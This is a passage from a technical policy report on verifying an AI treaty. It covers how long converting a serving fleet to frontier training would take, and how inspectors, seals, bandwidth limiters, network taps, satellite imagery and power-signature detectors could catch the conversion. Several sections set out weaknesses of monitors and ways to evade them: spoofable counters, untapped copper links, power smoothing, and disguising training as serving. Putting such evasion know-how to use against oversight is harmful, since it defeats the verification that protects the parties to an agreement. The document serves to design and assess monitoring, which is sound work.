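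An owner who already trains large models elsewhere can copy tested software to the converted fleet within hours or days. The software still needs some tuning, because the best way to divide a model depends on the network and the number of servers. When the team using Lablup's cluster went from 16 servers to 60, training speed fell from 5,500 tokens per second to 4,267, and the engineers had to change how they divided the model. An experienced owner may also have improved software that others lack. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which setting up communication among 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds. Meta's own version of the communication software does this for 98,000 GPUs in about 200 seconds.

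An owner who has never trained at scale also has to learn to recognise failures unrelated to cabling. *SIGMA* lists three that took 4, 11 and 14 days to diagnose: a calculation error in the software and two cases of badly chosen model settings. The last one wasted 15 days of training. Meta's record shows how much experience helps. *ReviveMoE* reports that failures took up 56 per cent of the training time of Meta's OPT-175B, a model from 2022. Two years later, over 90 per cent of Llama 3's training time was useful, on far more GPUs. For a first-time owner, two to six months from a wired network to steady training is a reasonable estimate, based mainly on Imbue's few months and Microsoft's four. Hiring an experienced team could shorten this considerably, and so could a state order requiring another company to hand over its software.

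The table gives estimates for the reference fleet with a new full-speed network, a crew of 100 and an owner who already trains elsewhere:

| Step | Likely time | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and drivers | 1 to 3 days | Assumption |
| Checking and correcting cables | 1 to 6 days | Cabling speed; the upper end allows for an error like Imbue's |
| Testing and repairing links | 2 to 7 days | Imbue's 10 per cent, over one to four rounds |
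| Collective-communication tests | 1 to 3 days | Imbue's 12 to 24 hours, with repeats |
| Burn-in | 2 to 7 days | Advice from Patel and Nishball and RDP |
| Replacing bad parts | 3 to 5 days each, alongside other steps | Assumption in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* |
| Training software | Hours to 2 days, alongside other steps | Patel and Nishball; AMD |
| Trial run and scale-up | 1 to 3 weeks | Five doublings and the failure calculation |

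Done one after another, these steps take about two to seven weeks. The owner can save time by testing each finished part of the network while workers cable the rest. If a throttled fleet was used for training before its owner unplugged the cables, it mainly needs the cable and link checks and a short trial run, which should take days. In a fleet with a shared network, earlier training jobs have already tested the hardware.

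## What inspectors and instruments on site would notice

Giving the reference fleet a full back-end network means installing 2,560 switches, opening 4,096 servers and laying nearly 100,000 links. An inspector in the hall would be very unlikely to miss this work. But the thinnest network described earlier needs only 320 switches, and an owner whose fleet already shares a training network can start without changing any cabling. So the on-site checks a verifier needs depend on the fleet's starting state.

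*Article VII* of the draft AI treaty from If Anyone Builds It would require parties to accept continuous verification at declared sites. The methods it lists include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and the operator's declarations of what the chips are doing. Each method detects different steps of a conversion.

### The traces of each step

| Step | Trace in the building | What would catch it | Innocent explanation |
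|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | New circuits and pipes leading to empty racks | Photographs, building plans | Room for growth |
| Mounting switches | 16 to 128 new racks | Inventory, cameras | Replacement of old switches |
| Adding network cards | Opened servers, broken seals, extra ports, short outages | Seals, random visits | Repairs |
| Pulling fibre | Fuller trays, new bundles, large crews | Photographs, cameras, interviews | A faster storage or front-end network |
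| Refitting jumpers or transceivers | Filled sockets, broken seals on ports | Seals, cameras | Replacement of failed parts |
| Testing | Hours of full-speed traffic on every link | Traffic counters, limiters | Tests after an upgrade |
| Changing software | Fewer answers leaving the fleet | Front-end counters, job records | Maintenance, low demand at night |
| Training | All pods exchanging data every few seconds | Limiters, taps | Very few on this scale |

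Most of these checks compare the hall with an earlier record of it. At the first inspection, the verifier's staff would count the switches, cards and transceivers, and photograph every rack and fibre tray. They would also put numbered seals on everything that should stay closed, such as empty card slots, unused switch ports and patch panels.

Seals and cameras preserve evidence of work done between inspections. If workers open a sealed server and close it again, the inspector will find the seal broken. Camera recordings show when the work happened and how many people did it, which helps distinguish one technician replacing a part from a hundred people installing fibre cable.

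The owner may also suspect inspectors of spying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, notes that nuclear arms control has dealt with this problem for decades by having the host country's representatives accompany inspectors at all times. An escorted visit is still useful as long as the inspectors choose which racks to see.

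### Repairs and upgrades

The number of servers opened each day is much better evidence of a conversion than any single open server, because operators open servers all the time. At the failure rate IBM experienced, 2 to 5 per cent a month, technicians would open between 82 and 205 of the reference fleet's servers in an ordinary month, or about three to seven a day. A crew of 100 adding network cards to the whole fleet in eight days would open 512 a day.

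Broken seals need the same caution. If inspectors sealed every server and checked 20 of them a month later, they would have a 33 to 64 per cent chance of finding at least one seal broken by ordinary repairs. To tell whether a broken seal came from a repair or a conversion, they need the maintenance records and the failed part. They should also count the server's network ports, because conversion adds ports but repair does not.

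Upgrades to the storage or front-end network are harder to distinguish from a conversion because they also add ports and fibre. Inspectors can usually tell them apart by following the new cables. Storage cables end at storage servers, and front-end cables lead towards the outside connection. Only a back-end network for large-scale training needs layers of switches that connect all the pods.

An agreement could also require the owner to announce such work in advance and submit a cabling plan. Inspectors would then only have to show that the work was unannounced or differed from the plan, not prove what the owner intended.

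### How many racks to inspect

Inspectors don't have to look at every rack. If a conversion has changed a fraction f of the racks, a randomly chosen rack is unchanged with probability 1 − f. With n random racks, the probability of finding at least one changed rack is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If half the fleet has changed, five racks are enough for a 97 per cent chance:

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

If only 5 per cent has changed, inspectors need about 60 racks for a 95 per cent chance:

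1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

| Share of racks changed | Racks needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 5 |
| 20 per cent | 14 |
| 12.5 per cent | 23 |
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |

The 12.5 per cent row represents an owner who connects only 4,096 of the 32,768 accelerators, as in the earlier reinforcement learning example. Even then, inspecting 23 racks is enough, which would take two inspectors about two hours at ten minutes per rack.

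The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every changed rack they check. If they notice only half of the changes, f becomes f/2, and they must check 11 racks instead of five to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a half-converted fleet. The formula also assumes that inspectors choose racks at random and that the owner learns of the choice too late to prepare. Inspectors can meet both conditions by drawing rack numbers by lot after they arrive. The formula slightly understates the chance of detection because inspectors would not check the same rack twice.

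Adding racks to the sample does nothing for a visit that comes too early. The next table follows a crew that adds network cards rack by rack and finishes in eight days:

| Time of visit | Share changed | Chance with 5 racks | Chance with 20 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before work starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 day | 12.5 per cent | 49 per cent | 93 per cent |
| After 2 days | 25 per cent | 76 per cent | Over 99 per cent |
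| After 4 days | 50 per cent | 97 per cent | Over 99 per cent |

From the fourth day on, the extra 15 racks make almost no difference. The timing of visits therefore matters more than the number of racks for a large conversion, so a verifier with a limited budget should spend it on more frequent short visits.

Inspectors can check a sample of racks to find changes that are spread over many of them. New switches are concentrated in a few racks, which a sample could miss, so inspectors should walk through the whole hall and count the switches. In a throttled fleet, the change may be in the patch panels or the switch settings, and inspectors would then miss it if they checked only the server racks.

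### What the staff know

A conversion that needs new cabling involves a lot of people. Baker and colleagues recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes partly because they need no new technology, but warn that the results depend on how many people take part and how loyal they are. For example, if each person independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the work, the chance of at least one report would be 95 per cent with 300 workers but 10 per cent with ten engineers.

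The real chance is lower if the workers don't know what the network is for. A fibre installer can truthfully describe the job as an upgrade. Interviewers should therefore ask how many links the crew laid, between which racks and by what date, and compare the answers with the owner's declaration. Engineers who run the job scheduler know more about the purpose, but there are far fewer of them.

### A prototype that measures traffic

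Instruments can detect the training itself. In July 2026 Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a prototype that covers the whole process from measurement to alarm. They built it on the two servers with four A100s that they used for the comparison described earlier. A monitoring program on each server reads the network card's counters and reports to a central database every 15 seconds. The database sends an alarm when traffic exceeds an agreed level.

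They trained two language models of different designs, splitting each across both servers. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB per second, somewhat more than in that comparison. Serving text produced only about 10 KB per second. Because the gap is so large, they could set an alarm threshold far from both values, at 1 MB per second.

They also tried low-communication training, which could in principle stay below such a threshold. Each server trained alone for 500 steps before the two exchanged results. This cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, and the link was idle most of the time. But each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB per second, at least 15,000 times the serving average, which set off the alarm.

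With readings every 15 seconds, an alarm based on the momentary rate could miss an exchange of gradients, which can finish in milliseconds. The counters still add its bytes to the running total, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin put more trust in a second alarm, which goes off when the total reaches 2 GB in an hour. In standard training, one exchange for their model of 8 billion parameters transfers about 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter, eight times that limit.

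The volume alarm can also go off for innocent reasons. A service generating images at the peak rate of about 700 KB per second would send 2.5 GB in an hour, which would trigger the alarm.

The prototype's main weakness is that it runs on the owner's machines and the owner controls every report. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". It also monitors only the main network card and the links inside the server, so it would miss traffic on a management network. They estimate that an engineering team could install such software in a few person-weeks, so it is a reasonable first step for a company that wants to reassure its own government. A rival state would need hardware it can trust.

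### Two proposed caps

A bandwidth limiter sits at the edge of a pod and caps how much data can pass at a fixed amount. The verifier doesn't have to rely on the owner's reports and only needs to check the device and make sure that no other route exists. Deciding where to set the limit is difficult, and two published proposals differ by a factor of 1,000.

Scher and Thiergart suggest an illustrative 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), or 125 KB per second, for a pod of 128 chips. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (2026) recommends 1 gigabit per second (Gb/s), or 125 MB per second, for a pod of 72 chips.

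Scher and Thiergart started with the 13 MB per second that a pod might need for training with low-communication methods, and divided it by 100 to make such a run about 100 times slower. The result, roughly 125 KB per second, is still just above the 85 KB per second that the pod needs for text.

Lucid Computing started from serving, and asked how much data the busiest legitimate pod could need. It assumed newer chips, data formats that add to the size of each token, and users who send many images:

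| Assumption | Scher and Thiergart | Lucid Computing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens a pod reads per second | 40,000 | 450,000 | 11 |
| Bytes per token, with packaging | 2.1 | 12 | 6 |
| Increase for images | None | Up to 11-fold | 11 |
| Margin above expected traffic | 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 1.4 |

Multiplied together, the four ratios come to about 1,000, which accounts for the whole gap.

Packaging can add even more data than Lucid Computing assumes. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), estimates that a unit of 256 GPUs generating 385,000 tokens a second would send 0.77 Gb/s. A common format for streaming answers adds about 250 bytes of packaging (labels and punctuation) to each token. Without it, at 17 bits a token, the same answers would need less than 1 MB (0.008 Gb) per second. An operator who added the packaging outside the pod could therefore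 accept a much lower cap on data leaving the pod. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting many pods to text and more closely supervising those that generate images.

The next table shows how long several transfers would take under each cap, assuming that one pod holds a whole copy of the model:

| Transfer | At 1 Mb/s | At 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's gradients, standard training (812 GB, needed every 6.2 seconds) | 75 days | 1.8 hours |
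| Llama's gradients, low-communication training (8.12 GB, needed every 620 seconds) | 18 hours | 65 seconds |
| Loading Llama (812 GB) | 75 days | 1.8 hours |
| Loading a 6 TB model | 18 months | 13 hours |

Both caps would stop standard training. The higher cap would hardly slow low-communication methods if they work as well as Scher and Thiergart fear, though nobody has shown that they do for a model of this size. The lower cap would also be effective against pipeline parallelism. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a pipeline-parallel run under that cap would process 12.5 tokens a second, or perhaps 1,250 with compression, compared with 2.6 million for Meta's training of Llama.

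Lucid Computing accepts the higher cap because it aims only to prevent the training of models about ten times as large as today's biggest, which it assumes have 6 trillion parameters. A training copy of a 60-trillion-parameter model would need the memory of at least 36 pods, so the pods would have to exchange data constantly even with low-communication methods. The design also sends every request to a random pod and bars pods from contacting one another directly, so data meant for a particular pod would usually reach the wrong one.

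According to Lucid Computing, these measures together would make such a run at least 350 times slower. An assessor should not rely on that number. Lucid Computing develops such systems, so it has an interest in the result, and an AI research tool based on Anthropic's Claude generated the appendix that contains the calculations. According to the appendix, the factor falls to as little as 25 if the owner decides which pods share a router, so it recommends that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. As of publication, nobody had built the design or tested it against an adversary.

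The design also does not cover models small enough to fit in one pod, or further training done within a pod. An agreement that forbids training at today's frontier would need the lower cap or something close to it.

Neither limiter works if data can go around it. Scher and Thiergart note that a hidden radio link as fast as a 5G phone's could carry enough data for some kinds of distributed training, so they propose enclosing pods in metal cages that block radio signals. Lucid Computing wants inspectors to look inside every server at the start for undeclared network parts. A limiter is also more useful for warning of a conversion than for delaying it, because, as Scher and Thiergart acknowledge, an owner who openly leaves the agreement could easily remove it.

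### Loading a model through the limiter

Llama would take 75 days to load at 1 Mb/s, so a cap that tight is impractical without some exception. Scher and Thiergart propose a limiter with a physical switch between two speeds, for example 1 Mb/s and 400 Gb/s. At 400 Gb/s, Llama loads in about 16 seconds. The operator could use the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, and a camera would record the switch's position.

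An owner could try to use the fast setting to exchange gradients between pods. If each opening allowed one exchange, the pods would train separately for 48 hours in between, or about 28,000 steps at Llama's pace. The low-communication experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite went up to 500 steps between exchanges. A short opening every two days is therefore a small risk on present evidence, as long as the limiter also caps how much data can pass each time.

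Sarbakysh and Moskvin also suggest that the verifier could judge traffic by its total over a long period, allow rare bursts, or have a trusted server check the model before passing it on to the pod. Because loading a model sends data only into the pod, a limiter could also open the incoming side and keep the outgoing side closed, which would still prevent pods from sharing gradients.

Lucid Computing proposes no special arrangement. Under its cap, a 6 TB model takes about 13 hours to load, which is tolerable for a new release every few weeks but slow when a failed pod has to restart.

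Records of when models are loaded are also useful evidence. A fleet that serves finished models needs a new copy after a release, a failure or a change in demand, while one that generates attempts for reinforcement learning needs updated parameters repeatedly as the model learns. Frequent loads of slightly different models would be a reason to ask questions, even if traffic between the pods stayed low. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that limits on traffic may also not stop methods that train only a small part of a model.

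### Why a shared network needs instruments

A fleet on a shared network can start training within hours with no change to its racks, cables, cards or seals. Random visits can't detect the conversion, because an inspector who opened every server would find nothing new. Only instruments or a report from a member of staff can reveal it. The same applies to pods that software can join through optical circuit switches.

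Simple traffic counters may not be enough to tell training from serving. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested serving without shared caches of intermediate results. In DeepSeek's system, a server can read more than 40 GB of such data per second. Serving a mixture-of-experts model adds more traffic between servers. A busy serving fleet could therefore exceed a threshold of 1 MB per second many thousands of times over without training anything.

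The pattern of network traffic should be more informative than its volume. When the fleet is serving models, heavy traffic mostly stays within each group of servers that runs one copy of a model, or goes to storage. In standard training, all 256 pods of the reference fleet would exchange data in step every few seconds. Counters on the links between the upper layers of switches could show this difference without recording any content. This expectation follows from how the two workloads operate, but nobody appears to have tested it on a large fleet that uses all the current serving techniques.

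A verifier that can't install instruments can either insist on separating the pods, which throttles the network they share, or accept that it will learn of a conversion only from staff or from evidence gathered outside the building. The scheduler's records are easy to get, but the owner produces them and could alter them.

### Network taps

A network tap copies or measures the traffic on a link, so the verifier can examine what the accelerators exchange as well as how much. On an optical link, the tap can be a simple splitter that diverts part of the light. Cankaya points out that financial exchanges already use fast taps to record trading traffic for regulators. To protect the owner's secrets, the tap would send the verifier only timestamps and hashes (short codes that identify data without revealing it). The owner would keep the data and produce it for checking when asked.

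Baker and colleagues set demanding requirements for such a system. The taps have to cover every accelerator, or at least every server, and record a random sample of everything that goes in or out, including the small programs the accelerators run. Both sides need to examine the design, which should preferably be simple, open and the same in every country. The owner must be able to confirm that the taps contain nothing designed for spying or sabotage, and the verifier needs enclosures that reveal tampering. If the servers encrypt their traffic, the owner has to provide the keys in a controlled setting. Analysing the sample takes a separate small cluster that both sides trust.

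There is too much data to record all of it. A tap on a 100 GB-per-second link would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds. If all 256 pods of the reference fleet trained at Llama's rate, they would send about 34 TB per second, or nearly 3 million TB a day. Keeping one-millionth of that would leave a manageable 3 TB a day.

Analysing the recorded traffic is the least developed part. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to prove from such recordings that a cluster ran only the program its owner declared. Detecting a conversion requires less, because the verifier only has to recognise large-scale training. But even the basic engineering is at an early stage. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* leaves open whether to hash whole data packets or only their contents. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo has built prototypes of a tap and of a limiter for small groups of chips.

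Cost is a smaller obstacle. Cankaya estimates that taps on the front-end network would add less than 0.01 per cent to the cost of the data centre, and taps on the optical links of the back-end network would add 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. For Colossus 1, which Cankaya values at about $9.3 billion, the back-end taps would cost roughly $19 million to $140 million.

Copper cables, which connect the 72 GPUs in Nvidia's newest racks, are hard to tap because they can't be split like fibre. Cankaya expects manufacturers to need at least a year to produce a suitable device. This matters less for a fleet of small pods, because training on thousands of accelerators has to send data over the optical links between racks, which can be tapped. But Google's largest groups of closely linked chips contain more than 9,000 each, and Cankaya warns that a whole frontier training run could take place inside one without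 crossing a tap between groups. For those fleets, the verifier would need taps or limiters within the group.

Estimates of when these instruments could be ready vary widely. Lucid Computing says its design uses mature parts and is ready for rapid deployment. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* gives a guess that measures such as bandwidth limits might take around a year to introduce, and Scher and Thiergart expect less than two years. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that rules on what data centres compute cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe needs purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, trusted by both sides, that can check confidential data. In the first year of an agreement, a verifier would therefore have to rely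 mainly on inspectors, seals, cameras and perhaps simple limiters, which makes fleets with a shared network the hardest to monitor.

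## What satellites and electricity data would show

Inspectors, seals, taps and limiters all need the owner's consent. Without that consent, a government has to judge a fleet from outside, using satellite images, measurements of the heat leaving the site and data on its electricity use. Satellite images are good for following the construction of a data centre at a known site, but a conversion happens inside an existing building.

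### What each method measures

Optical satellites effectively take ordinary photographs. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres wide, small enough to show cleared land and large buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which uses such images to study two data centres, recommends pixels of 50 centimetres or smaller for identifying substations, generators and cooling towers. Counting the small fans on a chiller, a machine that cools the halls, requires pixels of about 30 centimetres or smaller.

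Thermal infrared satellites measure the heat that surfaces give off. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat, so warm cooling units are a sign that the accelerators are working. In March 2026 SatVu launched HotSat-2, whose resolution of up to 3.5 metres should be enough to distinguish a row of chillers from the roof beside it. Radar satellites send out their own signal, so they can follow construction at night and through the clouds that block optical images. The Federation of American Scientists leaves the use of both thermal and radar images on data centres to future research.

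Electricity data range from a utility's public statement of how many megawatts a site will receive to meter readings taken several times a second. Utility and grid records leave out any power the owner generates on site. Technicians can clamp a fast meter to the incoming cable without entering the data halls, but a foreign owner would still have to allow it.

| Method | What it measures | How finely | What it misses |
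|---|---|---|---|
| Optical images | Buildings, cooling units, substations, vehicles | 10 m free, 30 to 50 cm for sale | Everything indoors |
| Thermal infrared | Heat from roofs and cooling units | Up to 3.5 m | Changes between passes |
| Radar | Buildings and ground works, in any weather | Little tested on data centres | Everything indoors |
| Utility and grid records | Average or maximum power | Megawatts, over an hour to a month | Power generated on site, fast swings |
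| Fast meter on the supply | Power from moment to moment | Several readings a second | The purpose of the work |

### Estimating a site's size from its cooling

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research organisation estimates the power of the sites in its public database. Analysts identify the type of cooling equipment in satellite images, count the units and measure their fans. A statistical model then uses these measurements to estimate cooling capacity, and from that the power of the computing equipment. For one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document.

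Most estimates of a data centre's power are rough. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of the other figures available for comparison, but it had tuned the model partly on the same data. The Federation of American Scientists reports an estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus 1, compared with a published figure of 300 megawatts. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI's model once put a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because analysts had mistaken its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

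These figures show how much heat a site could remove, but not how heavily the site is being used, because an image doesn't show how fast the fans are spinning.

The reference fleet would be hard to detect. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* (Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) estimates that the computing equipment in a cluster of 24,000 H100s draws 30 megawatts. At that rate, the reference fleet's equipment would draw 41 megawatts, slightly less than the 45 estimated from Colossus 1's power supply. Epoch AI adds 20 to 40 per cent for cooling and other losses at peak, which brings the whole site to between 49 and 57 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many below 100. Standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of accelerators with no obvious cooling fans outside.

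In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 78 per cent. A verifier should therefore take the locations of serving fleets from declarations and chip records, and check them against images.

### The conversion steps from outside

Building a new hall for training gives observers the most warning. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and satellite images show the land clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof and cooling plant in turn. Images can also show that a company's claims are wrong. Khazna, a data-centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures at its Ajman site were complete. An image from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only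 nearing completion in August.

Converting an existing hall skips almost all of these stages. Workers mount switches, open servers and pull fibre indoors, where satellites cannot observe them. Colossus 1 went from training Grok to serving Claude in 2026, and the change did not require a different roof, cooling tower or substation.

The most likely change outside the building is extra power and cooling equipment for the new network, which the site would need only if it had no spare capacity. In the Omaha example, each large fan accounts for about 15 megawatts of cooling, so a third of one fan's capacity could remove the heat from all 2,560 switches and their transceivers. Air-cooled chillers are smaller, so a site that uses them might need a few more. A sharp satellite image could show the new chillers, but operators also add chillers for hotter summers or newer servers. A new substation or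 power line would be easier to notice, but a network of this size would hardly need one.

Deliveries would leave even less evidence in satellite images. If a lorry carries 20 racks, the 128 switch racks arrive in seven loads, with a few more for fibre and smaller parts. Any large data centre regularly receives replacement equipment, and a lorry appears in an image only if it is there when the satellite passes. An assessor who already knows of an unexplained order for transceivers has more reason to look for these deliveries.

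A crew of 100 to 300 could fill as many parking spaces for several weeks. An analyst can count cars in satellite images at 50 centimetres per pixel, but the Federation of American Scientists considers vehicles weak evidence because they show only that people are on site. Building work also often continues after a data centre opens. An October 2025 image of Colossus 1, which was already running, still showed a storage yard with what were probably mobile containers.

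At an assumed $1,000 per image, daily satellite images of one site for a month would cost $30,000, a small sum for a government. If they showed a lasting rise in the number of cars but no visible construction, that would be a fair reason to ask for an inspection.

Turning servers off to add network cards reduces the heat the site gives off. Working on 50 servers at a time lowers the reference fleet's load by about 0.5 megawatts, or 1.2 per cent. Ordinary changes in demand are far larger, since DeepSeek had 18 per cent fewer servers in use on average than at its peak. If the owner shut down the whole fleet to speed up the work, the load would fall by 41 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier could confirm an emergency shutdown of a data centre from its power draw, and potentially from thermal images, and the same check would work here. A shutdown of several days is unusual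 enough to need an explanation, but a power failure or cooling fault could explain it.

### The power of the new network

At the wattages that Wang and colleagues assume, the full network with 64-port switches draws 4.7 megawatts, or about 11 per cent of the reference fleet's 41 megawatts. This is supported by a second estimate from Epoch AI, which multiplies server power by 1.14 to cover all other computing equipment, including switches. If the 41 megawatts already include that equipment, the servers use 36 megawatts and everything else uses 5. Those 5 megawatts also have to cover storage, so 4.7 for the network is probably somewhat high. The thinnest network, with 320 switches, would draw 0.6 megawatts, or about 1.5 per cent.

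Satellite images could not distinguish either amount. Estimates based on them can be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, so an estimate for a 41-megawatt fleet could fall between 29 and 57 megawatts.

Monthly electricity records are more precise, but they also vary with the weather. Google's data centres used 9 per cent more power than their computing equipment over 2025, while Epoch AI assumes 20 per cent more at peak, when hot days require more cooling. For the reference fleet, the difference between those two figures is 4.5 megawatts, almost as much as the full network draws.

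A meter that measured only the computing equipment would avoid this problem. Switches draw nearly the same power regardless of traffic, so adding the full network should appear as a step increase in power that lasts day and night. But adding a few thousand accelerators would produce a similar increase, and the increase from the thinnest network would be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

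### How training changes the load

Training also changes how power use varies over the day, even in a fleet that needs no new equipment. People send more requests by day than at night. If the reference fleet's power followed demand as closely as the number of DeepSeek's servers in use does, it would peak at 41 megawatts and average about 33. A large training run uses roughly the same power day and night.

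A flat daily curve is still weak evidence of conversion. DeepSeek fills its quiet hours with research and training, other operators can run bulk inference jobs overnight, and a service with users on several continents has a smaller daily dip. Total energy use is also inconclusive. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate that in the worst case a power record alone can't rule out hidden work larger than the machine's declared capacity, although further checks reduce this to about 6 per cent of that capacity.

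The swings within each second are more distinctive. In synchronous training, the accelerators compute together and then wait while they exchange gradients, so their power rises and falls in step. Published measurements suggest a drop of about 30 per cent during the exchange, which would be 12 megawatts in the reference fleet. Ontiveros and colleagues describe loads that go from full to nearly idle within fractions of a second. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* reports the same pattern in the rack, the data centre and the grid connection, where the swings can reach tens or even hundreds of megawatts. Serving power fluctuates too. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements in which reading a prompt and generating an answer show up as separate phases. But separate pods handle different requests, so these fluctuations largely cancel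 out across the fleet.

Swings this fast show up only in electricity meter data, not in thermal images, because the cooling water and the building even out the heat before it reaches the roof.

Grid operators dislike these swings, which can stress equipment and disturb the voltage for other customers. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, examines how to reduce them. The paper uses data from real operations, according to a post of the same title on Microsoft's Azure blog (BrijeshW, 2025). One of the paper's remedies, according to Nvidia, is smoothing inside the GB200 chip, which limits how quickly power can rise, maintains a minimum level and delays any drop.

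An owner can therefore have a good reason to install equipment that removes the clearest sign of training. If a battery smooths the power draw, the verifier can put the meter between the battery and the accelerators, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the smoothing happens inside the chip, there is nowhere to put a meter that avoids it, and nobody appears to have measured how much of the pattern would remain at a site's meter.

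### Telling training from serving by power

Four studies from 2026 test whether software can recognise training from such signals. They differ mainly in where they measure.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, place their power meter at the edge of the site. They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated five-minute records of training and serving. Training steps vary in length because one overheated or slow accelerator delays all the others, so the software looks for a repeating cycle whose speed drifts, using a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 per cent.

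In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measure much closer to the chip, using a current probe clamped around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 language models in training and in use, along with 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. The clearest sign of training is a short dip in power when the chip updates the model's parameters.

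In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) work without a probe, taking a reading every second from nine counters that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. But the owner's software reports these counters, so a foreign verifier would need tamper-resistant hardware before it could trust them.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses software that learns only from recordings of permitted work and raises an alarm at anything else, whereas the usual approach is to learn what training looks like.

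| Study | Data | Accuracy | Against disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues, site meter | Simulated five-minute records | At least 96 per cent detected, with 1 per cent false alarms | 87 per cent of runs caught within a day under the strongest disguise |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, probe on one H200 | 930 five-second recordings, plus 680 disguised | 97 per cent | 48 to 88 per cent for the hardest disguise, at least 98 with an extra rule |
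| Rahman and Tajdari, chip counters | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2 per cent | 43 to 87 per cent for the hardest cases |
| Kimpson, probe on one H200 | 23.4 hours of recordings | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | All 188 hidden episodes caught, typically within 3 seconds |

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms on a large fleet. Rahman and Tajdari's software mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training. At that rate, it would misclassify around 1,000 of the reference fleet's 32,768 accelerators at any time. Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours would produce about 3,700 an hour if every accelerator had a probe. But a conversion is easier to detect than one misused chip because it changes thousands of accelerators at once. A verifier could put probes on 100 accelerators chosen at random, ignore the dozen or so false alarms an hour, and respond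 when most of the probes raise an alarm together. This works only if the errors are independent. If serving a newly released model resembled training, every accelerator serving it would set off the alarm.

The site meter needs a similar correction. If each five-minute record has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the meter will produce about three a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduce the rate to about one day in a thousand by combining each day's records. Some permitted work would still cause false alarms, since servers that only process prompts or run bulk jobs may also follow a regular cycle.

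The software also looks only for cycles of up to about 3.3 seconds, while one step of Llama 3.1's training took 6.2 seconds. The range has to be extended to cover slower training, which is possible but requires a longer stretch of data for each measurement. Most importantly, the simulated serving load has never been compared with a real one and does not vary with the time of day, so the 96 per cent justifies a trial at a real site but should not yet be used for planning.

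### Could a state imitate a serving fleet?

Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that measurements of this kind would stop a determined state. They wrote that such a state might make training look like inference by running it 20 per cent slower, a delay it could easily accept. A run of 100 days would then take about 120.

The later experiments suggest that disguising training carries a larger penalty. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, and most of them still failed. In the simulations of the site meter, the most effective disguise required 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result, and it failed in most runs. But that figure comes from a very small model, and researchers have tried only a few disguises. A state that wanted a model badly enough might also accept using twice as much computation to get it.

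To address their own objection, Scher and Thiergart propose a temporary visit in which an inspector reads the code to confirm that the accelerators are serving a particular model, and records their power draw at the same time. After that, the verifier only has to check that the power draw stays close to the recording. An operator disguising training would have to match that specific model's pattern, which is much harder than just not looking like training. Kimpson's experiment is the first test of this idea with an external probe, and it detected at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training.

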